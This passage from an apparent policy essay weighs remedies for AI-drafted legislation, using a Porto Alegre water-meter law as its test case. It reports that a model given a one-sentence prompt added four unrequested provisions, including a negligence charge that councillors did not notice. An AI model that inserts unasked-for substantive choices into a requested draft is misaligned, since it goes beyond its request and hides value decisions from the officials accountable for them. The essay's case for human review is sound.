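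A vague definition is dangerous when the penalty is invalidation. A company that disliked a new safety law would have a reason to search the drafters' files for signs of chatbot use. If it found any, the court would have to strike down the law, even if every legislator had read and wanted each clause. Well-funded opponents would benefit most, since such searches are expensive. Legislators who did use AI would have a strong reason to destroy the evidence, which would defeat the purpose of the records rules.

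The ban also wouldn't stop people from causing the same problem. A legislator could still introduce a lobbyist's model bill without knowing where it came from. The ban would itself be a contested value choice that is very hard to change. If models improved so much that most Californians wanted help from them, opponents with just over a third of either house could stop the legislature from putting a repeal on the ballot. Supporters would then have to collect signatures for a ballot initiative.

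### Applying the remedies to Porto Alegre

The water-meter law is a good test case because its prompt, draft and final text are all public. Comparing the one-sentence prompt with the model's eight articles takes a few minutes and reveals all four unrequested provisions. If Rosário had attached the prompt and the draft to the bill, councillors could have seen that the negligence charge came from the model.

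The next step would be a list of choices. The table has six questions that a drafter could have asked him. For each, it gives the answer in the law that the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre published and another that a reasonable council could have chosen.

| Question for the sponsor | Answer in the law | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right to a free meter? | The user of the service | The owner, if the meter is on the owner's wall |
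| What happens if the household reports the theft late? | Unclear | It still gets a free meter but pays for water at its average past use |
| How long does the department have? | 30 days | 5 days if the theft cut off the water, 45 if it did not |
| What does the household get if the department is late? | Free water for the period without a meter | A fixed credit for each day of delay |
| Should a careless household pay for the new meter? | Yes, if someone proves negligence | No, because the thief is at fault |
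| Who decides what security is "adequate"? | Nobody in particular | The department, in a published list of approved locks |

Rosário could have answered the questions in half an hour, at five minutes each. He would probably have kept the free water, which he liked. The fifth question would have been the most useful, because the negligence charge limits the protection he wanted and there is no sign that he or anyone else considered it.

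Comparing rival drafts would have revealed less to the council. A second draft might well have replaced the free water with a fine, as the bill in Rio de Janeiro does. But the Rio bill also makes consumers pay when they are at fault, so a second draft might have contained much the same negligence rule, and comparing the two would not have shown the council that the rule was a choice.

A sunset clause would have been risky. With a three-year limit, the law would have expired on 23 November 2026, and households would have started paying for stolen meters again, because the courts generally held users responsible before the law passed. Renewal would have needed an absolute majority, so a few no votes on a day of poor attendance could have ended the protection. If only the negligence paragraph had expired, inaction would have helped households instead, so choosing which part expires is also a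 value choice.

A review would suit this law better than an expiry date. The department could report each year how many meters it replaced late, how much revenue it gave up and how many households it charged for negligence. Thieves took 505 meters in 2026, so if the department were late replacing one in ten, about 50 households would have had free water for a while. The council could then decide whether to pay for faster service. Bidders for the city's water concession will want to know what the 30-day deadline would cost them, so the council could vote on the six questions before it signs a contract, since changing the answers afterward would cost more.
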